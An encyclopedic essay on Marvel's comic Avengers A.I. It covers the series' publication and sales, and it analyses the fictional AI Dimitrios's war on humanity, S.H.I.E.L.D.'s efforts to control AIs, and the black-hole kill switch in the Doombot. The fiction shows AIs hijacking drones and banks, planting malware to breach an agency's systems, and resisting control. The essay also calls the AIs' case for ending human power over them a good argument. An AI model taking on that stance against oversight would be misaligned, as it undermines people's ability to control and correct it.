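# Marvel's Avengers A.I. and the machine mind Dimitrios

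## How the series began and who is in it

*Avengers A.I.* is a superhero comic that Marvel Comics published in twelve issues between July 2013 and April 2014. Sam Humphries wrote it and André Lima Araújo drew most of it. In the story, Hank Pym, a scientist and occasional superhero, writes a computer virus to destroy a robot called Ultron, but the virus unexpectedly keeps running after the robot is gone. It copies itself, changes, and becomes a population of artificial intelligences that live in a virtual world called the Diamond. One of these AIs, Dimitrios, sets out to exterminate humanity. Pym assembles a new branch of the Avengers, Marvel's best-known superhero team, to fight him, and most of the branch's members are machines.

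The fights are part of an argument about whether humans and the new AIs can live side by side. Dimitrios wants to get rid of the humans, while S.H.I.E.L.D., Marvel's fictional security agency, wants to control the AIs. Both positions are awkward for the Avengers, who have AIs on their own side.

### Ultron and the virus

Pym built the robot Ultron, which turned on him and then on the rest of humanity. Ultron has been an Avengers villain since 1968. In *Age of Ultron*, Brian Michael Bendis's ten-issue series from 2013, Ultron has already won when the story opens. His sentinels patrol the streets, and the surviving heroes hide under Central Park. One of them, Wolverine, travels back in time and kills Pym before Pym can build the robot. But in the history without Pym, the Avengers have broken up and the sorceress Morgan le Fay holds half the world, so Wolverine goes back again and stops his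 earlier self.

Pym, who now knows what is coming, offers not to build Ultron. Wolverine has seen what tampering with the past can do and wants history to run as it originally did. As a compromise, they agree that Pym will build the robot but give it a fail-safe. AIPT's *Is It Good?* (2013) described the events leading up to this as "lots and lots of stupid time travel brouhaha". The fail-safe is used in the last issue, when Pym passes an algorithm to Iron Man during an Avengers raid. The algorithm goes into Ultron and destroys him.

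Plot summaries of *Age of Ultron* describe Pym's weapon as a fail-safe and an algorithm, but Humphries called it "a self-replicating virus" in an interview that ran as Uproxx's *New details on Hank Pym's 'Avengers A.I.' team*. He said Pym had not predicted that it would survive the fight. It had been evolving without human help ever since, and Humphries called it "a new life form on planet Earth". The summaries end with Ultron dead and time itself damaged, and mention no leftover code, so Humphries seems to have added the virus's survival to get his own series going. Calling the weapon a virus makes its survival more plausible, because a program that copies itself is more likely to outlast the fight than an algorithm that shuts down one robot.

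### The one-shot in between

Marvel published a one-shot, *Age of Ultron* #10 A.I., between the two series. Mark Waid wrote it, and Araújo, who also drew *Avengers A.I.*, was the artist. The last issue of *Age of Ultron* came out on June 19, 2013, the one-shot on June 26 and *Avengers A.I.* #1 on July 3.

The one-shot is almost entirely about Pym. He has learned that his invention nearly ended the world, but also that the world fell into ruin in a future where he was dead and Ultron never existed. Shelby and Taylor (2013) recount the rest of the story in their review *Age of Ultron 10 A.I*. Pym looks back on a childhood of wild, useless inventions, which he gave up for practical work after his grandmother died. He remembers the boredom that led him to discover Pym particles, the substance behind his powers, and to become a superhero. At first the ruined future seems to prove that his life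 means little. Then he decides that the world fell apart without him because he matters, and he puts his costume back on. A one-page epilogue shows him working on a Doombot, a robot double of the villain Doctor Doom.

Dangermart's *Age of Ultron Book 10 AI review* (2013) praised Waid's script but found "no real clues as to the direction or approach" of the new series the issue was meant to introduce. The epilogue disappointed Shelby because Pym goes straight back to tinkering with robots as if he had learned nothing. Taylor added that Pym had followed his creative whims once before and created Ultron.

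That complaint is a good one, and Humphries had at least a partial answer to it. He told Uproxx that Pym finds his new power "both terrifying and empowering", and that assembling the team is part of how Pym takes responsibility for what he made. Humphries also told Kotaku that Waid had been involved since the early stages of *Avengers A.I.* and that his input was "invaluable".

### The team

Pym assembles the team, but the Vision leads it. Most of the cast belong to one family, which descends from Pym.

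Pym was a founding Avenger and has used several superhero names, including Ant-Man. He has a history of mental illness. Humphries, who has epilepsy, told Kotaku that earlier comics had sometimes treated Pym's illness like a cold that comes and goes, and that he wanted to write it as a chronic condition that Pym manages from day to day.

The Vision is an android and a longtime Avenger. The Observer-Reporter's *In Marvel's 'Avengers A.I.,' the machines rise* recounts that Ultron built him, which makes him something like Pym's grandson. The character had been dead for most of the previous ten years, and he returns with a new body. He was once "the one robot at the party", as Humphries told Kotaku, but he now has millions of brothers and sisters.

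Victor Mancha is also a child of Ultron, which makes him the Vision's younger brother. He first became known in *Runaways*, a Marvel series about teenagers on the run from their supervillain parents.

The Doombot more or less has Doctor Doom's mind and serves under duress. Pym has put a tiny black hole in his chest that will swallow him if he goes rogue or goes too long without a dose of Pym particles. Humphries told Uproxx that the Doombot values his existence like any other intelligent being, and left open whether he would obey or use what freedom he had to plot against his captors.

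Alexis is a new character, whom the team finds in an Atlanta hospital in the first issue with no memory of her past. Before the launch, Humphries told Uproxx that she was connected to Pym much as the Vision, Victor and Ultron are, and that she also had a connection to the Diamond, Dimitrios and the new AIs. According to later plot summaries, she and Dimitrios, the villain, are siblings, both among the first six AIs to come from Pym's virus. The group is known as the Six, and her title in it is the Protector.

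Monica Chang, the other human in the main cast, runs S.H.I.E.L.D.'s AI division and is not part of the family. Humphries told Nerdist, in *Sam Humphries Talks "Avengers A.I."'s Prime Directive*, that Chang had predicted the explosion of AI. She is a counterpart of the Chang he had already written in the Ultimate line, a separate Marvel continuity, though some coverage described her as an import from it. She is younger than the Ultimate version, does not head S.H.I.E.L.D. and has never been the Black Widow, a title the Ultimate version held. Captain America and the mutant Rogue join the group for the second half of the series.

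### Publication, numbering and sales

Marvel announced the series on March 29, 2013, and Wilding (2013) posted the press release in *COMICS* that day. The full text, which also appears in GoCollect's *Age of A.I* (2013), is mostly promotional, but it explains that Pym gathers the team and the Vision leads it. It leaves open which side Chang will take.

The series has no plain #7 or #8, which can confuse anyone looking for back issues. The seventh issue, from December 2013, features Daredevil as a guest and is numbered #7.INH because it ties in to *Inhumanity*, a storyline Marvel was running across many of its titles. The eighth, #8.NOW, went on sale January 8, 2014, according to GoCollect's *First Look at Avengers A.I. 8.NOW*. Its suffix comes from All-New Marvel NOW!, a sales campaign that presented certain issues as good places for new readers to start. The issue also began a new storyline,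 which Humphries, in a second interview on Uproxx, described as covering ten thousand years and the extinction of the human race.

Valerio Schiti filled in for Araújo on the art of #5 and #6. Marvel's listing, *Avengers a.I. (2013) #12* (2014), dates the final issue to April 30, 2014. Two paperbacks reprint the whole run. *Human After All* contains #1 to #6, and *12,000 A.D.* contains #7.INH and #8 to #12.

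By then the series had lost most of its audience, or at least most of its orders. Enright (2014), in *Marvel Month-to-Month Sales March 2014*, printed these estimates:

| Issue | Month | Estimated orders |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | July 2013 | 68,130 |
| #2 | August 2013 | 37,079 |
| #3 | September 2013 | 29,776 |
| #4 | October 2013 | 25,770 |
| #5 | October 2013 | 23,146 |
| #6 | November 2013 | 20,037 |
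| #7.INH | December 2013 | 19,879 |
| #8.NOW | January 2014 | 20,084 |
| #9 | February 2014 | 16,906 |
| #10 | March 2014 | 15,616 |

These figures count the copies that comic shops ordered. According to The Beat's *All-New Marvel Month-to-Month Sales January 2014* (2014), nobody tracked how many the shops sold, and the figures leave out digital sales. They are still good enough to show the trend. The drop after the first issue was normal for Marvel at the time. In the same set of estimates, *Mighty Avengers* lost 46% between its first and second issues, almost exactly what *Avengers A.I.* lost. The problem was that orders kept falling after that, by 10 to 20% an issue until November. The .NOW label added only about 200 copies, or 1%, in a season when it raised orders for *Iron Man* by 51%.

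Publishers Weekly observed that Marvel was "fairly consistent" about cancelling titles that fell below roughly 18,000 copies. *Avengers A.I.* fell below that level in February 2014 and ended in April. Enright saw "no relaunch in sight". Low orders are the obvious explanation for the cancellation.

### What Humphries said he was writing about

Humphries described the series fairly consistently in several interviews around the launch. He told Gizmodo that the overarching theme was "a metaphor of culture impacted by technology", or how a society copes when its technology keeps getting more sophisticated and nobody can stop it. He gave Nerdist nearly the same answer with the same examples, which were PRISM, drones, catfishing (luring people with a fake identity online) and "your loved one paying too much attention to their phone". He said that in the comic all this becomes the singularity, a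 hypothetical point when technological progress escapes human control.

In June 2013, newspapers revealed PRISM, the American government's programme for collecting communications from internet companies. Marvel had announced the series in March, so the scandal cannot have inspired the premise, and Humphries did not say that it had. He told Gizmodo that some story of this kind breaks every month. His editor, Lauren Sankovitch, asked in the Observer-Reporter's story whether your cellphone was now "going to be used against you".

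In March the pitch had been more about the AIs themselves. Good e-Reader, reporting on the announcement in *USA Today*, quoted Humphries as saying that the Marvel Universe was "being colonized by A.I.s" who might resent how humanity had treated them for the past hundred years. The site thought the key to the story was that humans cannot beat the AIs, so the two groups must find a way to coexist. Tom Brevoort, Marvel's executive editor, said that otherwise the AIs would wipe us out and we would become "very sad Cro-Magnons in a very short period of time". Humphries also said that AIs, as products of human ingenuity, would "remain a mirror to humanity". That remark fits the theme of PRISM and phones better than the colonization line does, but the AIs' possible resentment matters most for Dimitrios.

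Humphries told Gizmodo that he had read broadly for his research, and he named one thinker, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, whose work had "a particularly strong but subtle influence on this book". He mentioned three of Bostrom's subjects: superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field; existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster; and the simulation argument, about whether we might be living in a computer simulation.

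Bostrom's best-known book, *Superintelligence*, came out in the summer of 2014, after the last issue, so it cannot have been the source. But he had been publishing on all three subjects for years. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* dates from 1998, *Existential Risks* from 2002 and *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* from 2003. *The Superintelligent Will*, from 2012, argues that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* appeared in early 2013.

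Humphries named subjects but no titles, so we can only guess which of these he read, though the 2012 paper might be the best guess. He told Uproxx that AIs can be "carelessly brutal" without having a taste for brutality, because "their priorities and values can be different from ours". That is close to Bostrom's argument, but by 2013 a science fiction writer could have found the idea in many other places. The influence of Bostrom's subjects as a group is easier to see. When Nerdist asked what he was looking forward to bringing into Marvel's world, Humphries listed superintelligences, artificial life forms, simulated realities, human extinction and giant robots hitting each other. He also wanted to include an homage to Bostrom in the comic, but at the time of the launch he had not found the right place for one and had decided that naming a spaceship after Bostrom would be too frivolous.

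## Dimitrios and his case against humanity

Pym wrote his virus solely to destroy Ultron. By the second issue of *Avengers A.I.*, one of the virus's descendants, Dimitrios, is on every broadcast channel, leading a revolt against humans. Plot summaries disagree about how the virus produced him.

### From virus to six minds

According to Comic Vine's page about the Doombot, the virus itself becomes sentient and takes the name Dimitrios, but according to its page about Alexis, the virus evolves into the Diamond, from which the AIs emerge. World of Black Heroes' *Alexis (Character)* (2015), which credits what looks like a Marvel handbook, gives the most detailed account. In this version, the virus sent itself into cyberspace after the fight with Ultron and created six AIs before it expired. These First Six included Dimitrios and Alexis.

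The handbook version is probably right. It came out after the series ended, and it matches Alexis's memory, roughly halfway through the series, of being one of "the first six". The simpler version looks like an early guess, because in the first few issues Dimitrios was the only AI readers could easily connect to the virus. Comics: The Gathering's *Avengers A.I. #2* described him cautiously at that stage as an AI "seemingly created from the virus".

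The virus completes its task, but nothing switches it off. It creates six minds and then dies. The six evolve so fast that they fill the Diamond with millions of AIs within seconds.

Dimitrios seems to hate people because of how they have treated machines. According to Comic Vine, many of the Diamond's AIs hate humans for mistreating machines. The virus's purpose doesn't explain his hatred, since its target was a robot. The First Six all come from that virus but want different things. Humphries told Gizmodo that his robots would have desires "very different from each other" as well as from ours.

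The titles of the First Six suggest how much they differ. Alexis is the Protector, Dimitrios the Tactician, Bangalter the Conqueror, Cothran the Benevolent and Eton the Gardener, while Hey Kids Comics Wiki's *Avengers A.I. Vol 1 9* lists the Fountain as the Destroyer. The comic hardly stages the good argument about what to do with humanity that these differences could have produced. Bangalter, Cothran and the Fountain appear in #9 only in an illusion or vision. Comic Book Wire's *Avengers A.I. Vol. 2* complained that only three of the six affect the story, which made the whole group feel pointless.

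### The Diamond

World of Black Heroes describes the Diamond as a digital server, while Humphries called it the "virtual homeland of A.I." in a CBR News interview that Uproxx ran. It is drawn as a city. The Vision visits it in #3 and meets inhabitants with many kinds of bodies. In a review excerpted in Comic Book Roundup's *Avengers A.I. #3* (2013), Geoffrey Lapid of Comics Bulletin thought most of them were familiar science fiction types with third eyes or extra limbs. He was more excited by the AIs who had given up the human shape and looked like glowing green crystals.

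The size of the population is uncertain. Comic Vine gives billions, but World of Black Heroes and Humphries both give millions, so millions is the safer figure.

AIs can leave the Diamond by downloading themselves into a machine, as Alexis did when she took an android body. Humans can also enter it, and in #8 Pym announces that his party are "the first organic intelligences" to set foot there. Marvel Database's cast list for that issue includes a Lovelace Army, named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about programming a computer before anyone had built one.

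The Diamond also needs hardware in the physical world. In #4, Victor Mancha goes to an oil rig to investigate its host site. The rig blows up but the Diamond keeps running, so the rig was either never the real host or only one of several. Either way, the AIs' homeland runs on machines that somebody could find and destroy, which gives them a reason to worry about who controls the world outside.

### The campaign

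Dimitrios's first known victim is his sister, Alexis. According to World of Black Heroes, her future self warned her that Dimitrios would declare war on humanity, and she passed the warning on to Eton. Dimitrios encrypted her memories as she fled the Diamond, which is why the Avengers find her with no memory of her past, muttering "Dimitrios is coming".

Dimitrios has also been attacking secure military and intelligence systems. In #1, he sends hijacked S.H.I.E.L.D. drones to the Atlanta hospital where she is hiding, but the Avengers reach her first.

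In #2, Dimitrios gets a body by uploading himself into an old suit of Iron Man armor. Several robots who share his hatred of humans help him, including Joanie, a Life Model Decoy (a S.H.I.E.L.D. android built to pass for a human). Tony Stark, who is Iron Man, had rejected the armor because it had become self-aware, and Dimitrios sympathizes with it.

The armor is a less innocent victim than Dimitrios makes it out to be, and Stark had more to hold against it than its ability to think. It became sentient in *The Mask in the Iron Man*, a 2000 storyline in which it killed one of Stark's enemies and held Stark prisoner before sacrificing itself to save his life.

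The same issue has a much better example of mistreatment, and the heroes' side is responsible for it. Dimitrios reprograms a Sentinel, a giant robot built by humans to hunt mutants, and sets it loose in Washington. The Vision reprograms it again, which seems to make it conscious, and S.H.I.E.L.D. destroys it. Flip Geeks' *Comic Book Review* found the Vision's empathy with the robot moving, even if a machine that wakes up only to die is a bit of a cliché. A reader commenting on iFanboy's *Avengers A.I. #2* remembered the Sentinel as terrified when it died, and wrote, "They created life and killed it!" That is one fan's comment, but its account of what happened matches the review's.

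The Avengers now know that Dimitrios has two goals, to find Alexis and to destroy the human race. He pursues the second by trying to provoke a war between humans and machines. The attack on Washington makes people afraid of robots. He then has other AIs tamper with banks around the world, and the fear turns to anger as money disappears from people's accounts. At a protest outside one bank, Alexis foresees a man setting off a bomb. The encryption on her memory keeps her from telling the future from the present, so she lashes out before the man has arrived and injures several people in the crowd, which gives Dimitrios the kind of publicity he wants.

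S.H.I.E.L.D. tracks Dimitrios to the oil rig off the coast of Africa and approves an attack that would destroy the AIs sheltering there. Monica Chang lets Victor and the Doombot attempt one rescue first. Comic Vine describes the rescue as a trap. Victor throws the Doombot clear before the rig explodes, but he loses his own body and his mind is stuck in the Diamond. If Dimitrios set the trap, he used AIs in danger as bait. He also fights the Vision in #6, in what Barnett's Drunk on Comics review called "a video game scenario".

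From #8, Dimitrios's weapon is an app that makes people around the world riot when they download it. Pym, the Vision and the Doombot go into the Diamond with Captain America and Rogue to delete it. Comic Book Wire's reviewer thought an AI with Dimitrios's technical powers had no need to trick people into downloading anything. The app turns out to be a distraction while he gets into S.H.I.E.L.D.'s systems, which makes more tactical sense, though the reviewer felt that this only made the storyline more of a detour. Through the app, Dimitrios also takes over and uses people, which is roughly what he accuses them of doing to machines.

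### What he says, and what Marvel's advertising adds

Flip Geeks gives the closest description of Dimitrios making his case in an issue. In #2, he appears on all channels in the Iron Man suit, takes off the mask and uses the language of a slave revolt, presenting himself as the leader of an AI revolution against "the human masters".

Dimitrios's best-known slogan, "LIBERTY OR DEATH!", comes from an advertisement, not from his dialogue in the comic. Marvel's advance notice for #9, which Hey Kids Comics Wiki reproduces, starts as ordinary sales copy until Dimitrios takes it over. He promises to squeeze civilization "until you relinquish control over the Earth", then shouts the slogan and demands that humans acknowledge the AIs of the Diamond. The notice is a joke for readers of the order catalogue. It includes two strings of binary character codes. The first spells "awa", most of the last word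 of "get away", and the second spells "Can", the missing first word of the copywriter's closing question.

Marvel's other advertising describes Dimitrios differently. The copy for #2, in Comic Book Roundup's *Avengers A.I. #2* (2013), gives him "an axe to grind against humanity". The copy for #8 describes him as a "vengeance-seeking scion of Hank Pym and Ultron" who wants to eradicate civilization. Within two issues, Marvel advertised him both as someone bent on revenge and destruction and as a rebel who wants recognition and the Earth. Calling him Ultron's scion is also loose, since he came from a virus that Pym made and that killed Ultron.

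Reviewers disagreed about Dimitrios from the start. Dangermart's *Avengers A.I. #1 review* (2013) called him "a decent peg" on which to hang a new Avengers series. Comics: The Gathering found him "uninspired and flat" in #2 and struggled to care about his existence. Flip Geeks found him very menacing in the same issue but thought the idea of a robot revolution was stale. Comic Book Wire's *Avengers A.I. Vol. 1*, which covers the first six issues, describes him as a stock AI with a grudge. It also mentions that his sympathetic side fools one of the heroes, which is a reason not to assume he means everything he says.

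The Diamond made Dimitrios a more compelling villain than his speech had. After #3, Comic Book Roundup quoted Flip Geeks' opinion that the Diamond and Dimitrios's cause had both become more interesting. Hugo Robberts Larivière, who had given #2 a middling score, praised everything to do with the Diamond in #3. It makes sense that the two would improve together, because readers can easily dismiss a villain's talk about the suffering of machines until they meet some of the machines.

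In his review of #4, *Avengers A.I #4* (Berserk Anime, 2013), Larivière called the Diamond the strongest concept in the series and complained that Humphries had pushed it into the background to make room for superhero action. He gave the issue a C and dropped the series. His complaint was about storytelling, but the same choice also weakens Dimitrios's argument. Dimitrios claims to act for a whole population, and the less we see of them, the harder it is to tell whether they want his war. Many of them hate humans, but Alexis doesn't, and in #4 the Vision thinks it is worth trying to calm the people of the Diamond.

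### Does the grievance justify extermination?

The events of the comic support a better argument than the one in the reviewers' accounts of his speech. The new AIs think and want things, so it matters to them what humans do to them. Humans build such beings for a purpose and get rid of them when the purpose is served, or when the machine turns out to have a mind. Dimitrios can cite the Sentinel and the armor, though the armor is an awkward example for him. His own parent was a weapon that Pym didn't expect to outlast its target. Even the Doombot, who fights for the Avengers, does so with a black hole in his chest. If humans can also reach the hardware the AIs live on, every AI depends on the goodwill of humans, who have treated AIs poorly so far.

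This is a good argument for ending human power over AIs, but not yet for killing anybody. The AIs would be much safer if they controlled their own hardware, could defend it, and had a recognized right not to be destroyed or owned. That amounts to independence, and the demand for acknowledgement in the joke notice for #9 is closer to it than anything Dimitrios does in the story.

To justify extermination, Dimitrios would have to show that humans would still be too dangerous after they had lost control. He has some grounds for this claim, since Ultron fought the Avengers for decades until one scientist's program destroyed him. Another scientist could write a program to wipe out the Diamond, and no treaty would bind everyone who has a laboratory. The AIs can't move away either, as long as their world runs on machines in ours.

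But the AIs built a civilization in seconds, and Dimitrios can take over military drones and the world's banks, so they have ways to guard a server without killing billions of people, nearly all of whom have never built or harmed a robot. Some humans also change their minds about AIs. According to Comic Vine, Pym rebuilt the Doombot because he had come to believe that AIs were sentient and could no longer bring himself to "kill" one. The black hole shows that he didn't trust the Doombot much, but it still got better treatment than Ultron did. If Dimitrios's real motive is revenge, as the advertising has it, his case is even weaker, because killing innocent people in revenge is murder.

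Dimitrios also fails by his own standard. He locked away his sister's memories, sent armed drones after her, and turned the Sentinel into a weapon. An AI who accepted his reasoning about how those with power over machines treat them would have to worry about him too.

By the second half of the series, an ordinary AI has more to fear from humans than it did in the first issue, and Dimitrios's attacks are responsible for much of that. People turned on robots after Washington and the bank thefts, and Humphries told CBR News, in the interview that Uproxx ran, that "political pressure" would force S.H.I.E.L.D. to become more aggressive towards AIs.

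## The case for control and the case for coexistence

S.H.I.E.L.D. can want power over every AI without believing that they are all enemies. Dimitrios is one of millions of AIs, but he has already used the agency's own drones to attack a hospital.

### S.H.I.E.L.D.'s argument

Monica Chang predicted the spread of AI. Behind the Panels' *Avengers A.I. #1* (2013) recounts that, in issue #1, she has calculated that Pym's virus, which is still multiplying, can't lead to anything good. The attacks that soon follow confirm her prediction.

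The threat is hard to contain because it could be in almost any machine. Humphries told Uproxx that a villain is much more dangerous if he can inhabit any synthetic body. *In Marvel's 'Avengers AI,' the machines rise* (Moore, 2013) reported that Humphries and his editor saw the danger as able to strike anyone, anywhere and at any time. Marvel's advance copy for #2 warned that AI could use anything in your life against you, including bank balances, email passwords and secret journals. That was advertising, but the bank thefts in the comic support at least the warning about bank balances.

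Humphries told Uproxx that AIs "strike quickly and precisely" and plan twelve steps ahead. If S.H.I.E.L.D. waits for proof against a particular AI, it may not get any until that AI attacks.

Another argument for S.H.I.E.L.D.'s position is that even an AI that honestly means well can be dangerous, because somebody else can rewrite it. Alexis hurts people at the bank protest because Dimitrios has damaged her memory. Jessie Clatterbuck, a Life Model Decoy, carries his malware without knowing it. The contrast with humans isn't perfect, because Dimitrios's riot app works on them too, but they have to download it first.

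This is a good case for guarding military systems and being able to shut down a machine during an attack, but a bad one for destroying the Diamond, as S.H.I.E.L.D. sets out to do in #4. That would kill millions of AIs to stop one, and it probably wouldn't stop him, since the Diamond survives the loss of the oil rig.

### Chang and the Robot Hunter Squad

S.H.I.E.L.D.'s first target in the series is a human, Pym. It has manacled him and put a bag over his head so that Chang can question him, and an electric shock stops him when he tries to grow to giant size. Captain America has to step in. Chang refuses to back down and claims to be the only one who will save humans from the machines, according to Marvel's official biography, *Chief Monica Chang (Monica Chang)*. Pym is a founding Avenger and wrote the virus, so S.H.I.E.L.D. is mistreating the person whose help it most needs.

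Chang then puts him in charge of more AIs. Analog Addiction's *Avengers AI #1 Review* (2013) called this a leap in logic, since she blames him for the AI that got loose. Humphries gave Uproxx an answer of sorts, saying "you need to fight fire with fire". He thought a team of humans and machines would have an advantage over an enemy whose members all think alike. That is hard to reconcile with his comment to Gizmodo that his robots want very different things, but fighting fire with fire is sensible, because humans can't keep up with Dimitrios without help from other AIs.

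Marvel's biography suggests another explanation, that Chang's hostility in the interrogation was an act. She had studied Pym's work at Stanford and considered him a role model, and her Muslim faith led her to respect AIs as living beings. Pym joined her investigation to counter the anti-AI plans he thought she had, which, if the biography is right, gave her the partner she wanted.

The same page also has a simpler version, in which Chang starts out wanting to save the planet from machines and later comes to sympathize with them. This version fits the first issue better, and it fits Humphries' description of her to Nerdist as "dedicated to protecting humanity from the machine menace", though he may have been protecting a twist. Issue #4 opens with Chang praying. Larivière, reviewing the issue for Berserk Anime, liked the touch but thought it had little to do with the story. If her faith is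 the source of her respect for AIs, though, the prayer is closely tied to the story.

Chang, S.H.I.E.L.D.'s leading expert on AI, keeps disagreeing with the agency. When Dimitrios's Sentinel attacks Washington, she realizes that Dimitrios has overridden its consciousness, and she tries and fails to talk S.H.I.E.L.D. out of destroying it. In #4 she persuades the Avengers to go with the agents who are supposed to destroy the Diamond, because she is confident that the heroes will protect the AIs. She is using her position to work against her orders, which suggests that she doesn't expect to change the agency's mind by argument.

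S.H.I.E.L.D.'s director, Maria Hill, then moves Chang to the new Robot Hunter Squad, which confiscates or eliminates unregistered AIs. The squad is the agency's response to the political pressure that Humphries described to Uproxx. Its first known case also looks political, because Hill wants an easy win to prove the unit's worth. She sends it after Jessie, who had unintentionally helped Dimitrios take control of American technology. S.H.I.E.L.D. condemns Jessie to deactivation over Chang's protests. Hey Kids Comics Wiki lists a S.H.I.E.L.D. black site, or secret facility, among the locations in #9, where the agency may be holding her.

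To deactivate the captured Jessie, S.H.I.E.L.D. has to connect her to its mainframe, and Dimitrios has planted the malware in her so that it can get in this way. S.H.I.E.L.D. is right that a harmless-looking AI could be carrying something dangerous, but in its hurry to get rid of her it nearly lets the malware in, and only Chang's disobedience prevents it.

Chang's partner in the squad is Jocasta, a robot and an Avenger, who cares less about AI rights than Chang does, though they ought to matter to her personally. According to Marvel Database, Ultron built her to be his bride and tried to give her the mind of Pym's wife, the Wasp. She later fought beside the Avengers but never felt accepted by them. In comics after this series she becomes Tony Stark's chief robot ethicist, so her views evidently change.

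### The Doombot's black hole

Pym is more sympathetic to AIs than S.H.I.E.L.D. is, but he doesn't trust all of them. His new belief that they are sentient explains why he doesn't destroy the leftover Doombot head in his lab, but not why he gives it a new body and a place on a superhero team. According to Comic Vine, he also needs the Doombot to help fight Dimitrios, so his motives are mixed from the beginning.

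Pym has good reasons for caution. The Doombot believes that he is the real Doctor Doom and considers saving innocent lives beneath him. When Pym chats to him in #1, he is still just a head and torso in a harness, and he says his dearest wish is "to crush your pathetic freedoms beneath my boots", as Behind the Panels quotes him. Nobody should give that mind a powerful body without a safeguard. Pym could leave him in the harness forever, but that would show little respect for a sentient being. With the black hole in his chest, the Doombot can at least move around, have company and do something with his life, and a prisoner might well accept that bargain.

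Pym doesn't offer it as a bargain, though. He installs the device, gives the orders, and presumably decides what counts as going rogue. If the Doombot refused an order because the order was wrong, he would have to hope that Pym agreed.

The way the device works is even harder to defend. The Doombot needs regular doses of Pym particles, so he could behave perfectly and still die because someone had kidnapped Pym. A weapon that Pym had to fire would protect people from a rogue Doombot without this risk, although the Doombot might avoid being shot by attacking Pym first. Later writers seem to have dropped the problem. Pym dies after the series ends, and the Doombot disappears for a while, then reappears with the black hole still in his chest.

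Pym therefore has the kind of power over one AI that S.H.I.E.L.D. would like to have over all of them. His use of it is easier to justify because he is responding to one individual whose character is known and who has told Pym to his face what he wants to do. S.H.I.E.L.D. was ready to destroy everyone in the Diamond without asking what any of them wanted.

Later comics bear on whether the Doombot needs the device. Chase Stein, one of the Runaways, removes it while rebuilding him as a favor to Victor Mancha. The Doombot starts returning to villainy, and Victor talks him out of it. In *Ultron Forever*, set in a possible future, a hidden code also makes the Doombot try to replace Doom as ruler of the world, until a heartfelt talk with the Vision changes his mind. Pym was right about the danger. But friends could persuade the Doombot in a way that the threat of death could not, and he might never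 have made those friends if Pym had left him in the harness.

### Victor's doubts and his apparent death

Victor's history gives the Avengers just as much reason to worry. Ultron built him to join the team, learn its secrets and kill everyone in it. Victor knows this, and according to Comic Vine, it is why he hesitates when Pym recruits him.

The Runaways had faced the same problem years earlier. They often paired Victor with Molly Hayes, the only one of them strong enough to stop him alone, and another teammate was prepared to kill him if she had to. They also had a set of riddles that could shut him down. The first was whether God could make a sandwich so big that even He couldn't finish it. Ultron had made Victor extremely logical and religious, and the conflict left him catatonic until Molly answered that God could make the sandwich and would then finish it anyway.

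The riddles are a much better safeguard than the black hole. Each riddle works only once and its effect is temporary, so a mistake doesn't kill anybody. Victor had time to earn his teammates' trust, and by the time he meets Pym he has a record of resisting Ultron's control. Pym doesn't seem to have put a black hole in him. The Doombot hasn't had the chance to build a record like that, which is an argument for reviewing his case later. Pym's device has no obvious provision for such a review.

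In #4 Victor questions the motives of one of the groups in the conflict. Larivière complained in Berserk Anime that Victor's doubts give way almost at once to an overwhelming sense of purpose. It's a pity, because Victor has ties to both sides. He had a human mother, and Ultron gave him false memories of a childhood, so he could have asked questions that neither Chang nor the Vision would think of.

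Victor goes to the oil rig instead, where he loses his body. *Victor Mancha*, a crowd-sourced biography that Marvel marks as unverified, describes this as a sacrifice to save an AI civilization. That overstates it a little if the rescue was a trap, but he was certainly risking himself for AIs he didn't know.

Pym takes the loss hardest and locks himself in his lab for days. Then he traces a faint buzzing and recognizes it as Morse code for "Froot Loops", a cereal he and Victor had mentioned in their last conversation. The message reveals that Victor's mind is alive in the Diamond.

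Pym mourns Victor as he would a human relative, and his grief is better evidence of what he believes about AIs than anything he does with the Doombot. Victor's survival also changes the argument over the Diamond, because destroying it would now kill an Avenger. The millions of others there always had the same claim to live, but the heroes don't know them.

### The Vision between two peoples

The Vision joined the Avengers instead of helping Ultron destroy them. Humphries told Kotaku that among humans the Vision had been "at best, a minority, and at worst, a novelty". Now that there are millions of other artificial minds, he no longer has to measure himself against humans. Humphries told Gizmodo that he wanted to explore how this would change the Vision's view of humans.

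In #3 the Vision visits the Diamond and wants to be part of it. Marvel advertised the issue by asking whether he was a prisoner there or a savior, in copy that Comic Book Roundup reprints. He ends up helping the humans because the AIs want war, but he remains attached to the Diamond and is still trying to calm its people in the next issue.

Opposing the war doesn't make the Vision a supporter of S.H.I.E.L.D., whose agents have just destroyed the Sentinel he reprogrammed. In its advance text for #5, in Uproxx's *Preview* (2013), Marvel asked whether he would "bend to the will of S.H.I.E.L.D.", so the agency was evidently pressuring him. Either side could call him a traitor for protecting the other. Doug Zawisza of Comic Book Resources, whom Comic Book Roundup quotes on #3, found him "as conflicted as he's ever been" and thought the series lacked soul. But a Vision who felt no pull from the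 Diamond would be much less believable.

Ordinary people make his job harder. After Alexis lashes out at the bank protest, the crowd turns on her. Barnett describes the Vision trying to keep her from alarming an angry mob while she struggles with visions of her past. The crowd has a real complaint and can't know that Dimitrios tampered with her memory. Onlookers also rush in angrily in #3, though a reader on Comic Book Roundup thought they would be more likely to run away.

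### The comparison with mutants

Kotaku headlined its interview with Humphries "Robots Are The New Mutants (Kind Of)". In Marvel's comics, mutants are people born with superhuman powers. By then the X-Men, a team of mutants, had spent fifty years protecting a public that hated and feared them.

The comparison fits how people treat the AIs. The public blames all of them for what Dimitrios does, and S.H.I.E.L.D. hunts those who haven't registered, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Marvel's governments have also tried to register mutants. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money argues that supporters of a Mutant Registration Act always end up proposing one for other superhumans, because denying equality to one minority sets a precedent. The Robot Hunter Squad extends that precedent to machines.

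The comparison with mutants is weaker when it comes to bodies. A mutant generally has one body and can't separate a dangerous power from it. Jocasta has at times spread her mind across billions of androids, according to Marvel Database, including models built for combat, infiltration and heavy weapons. A government could reasonably restrict the combat models without restricting Jocasta herself. It would be much harder to restrict the energy beams that fire from a mutant's eyes without restricting the mutant.

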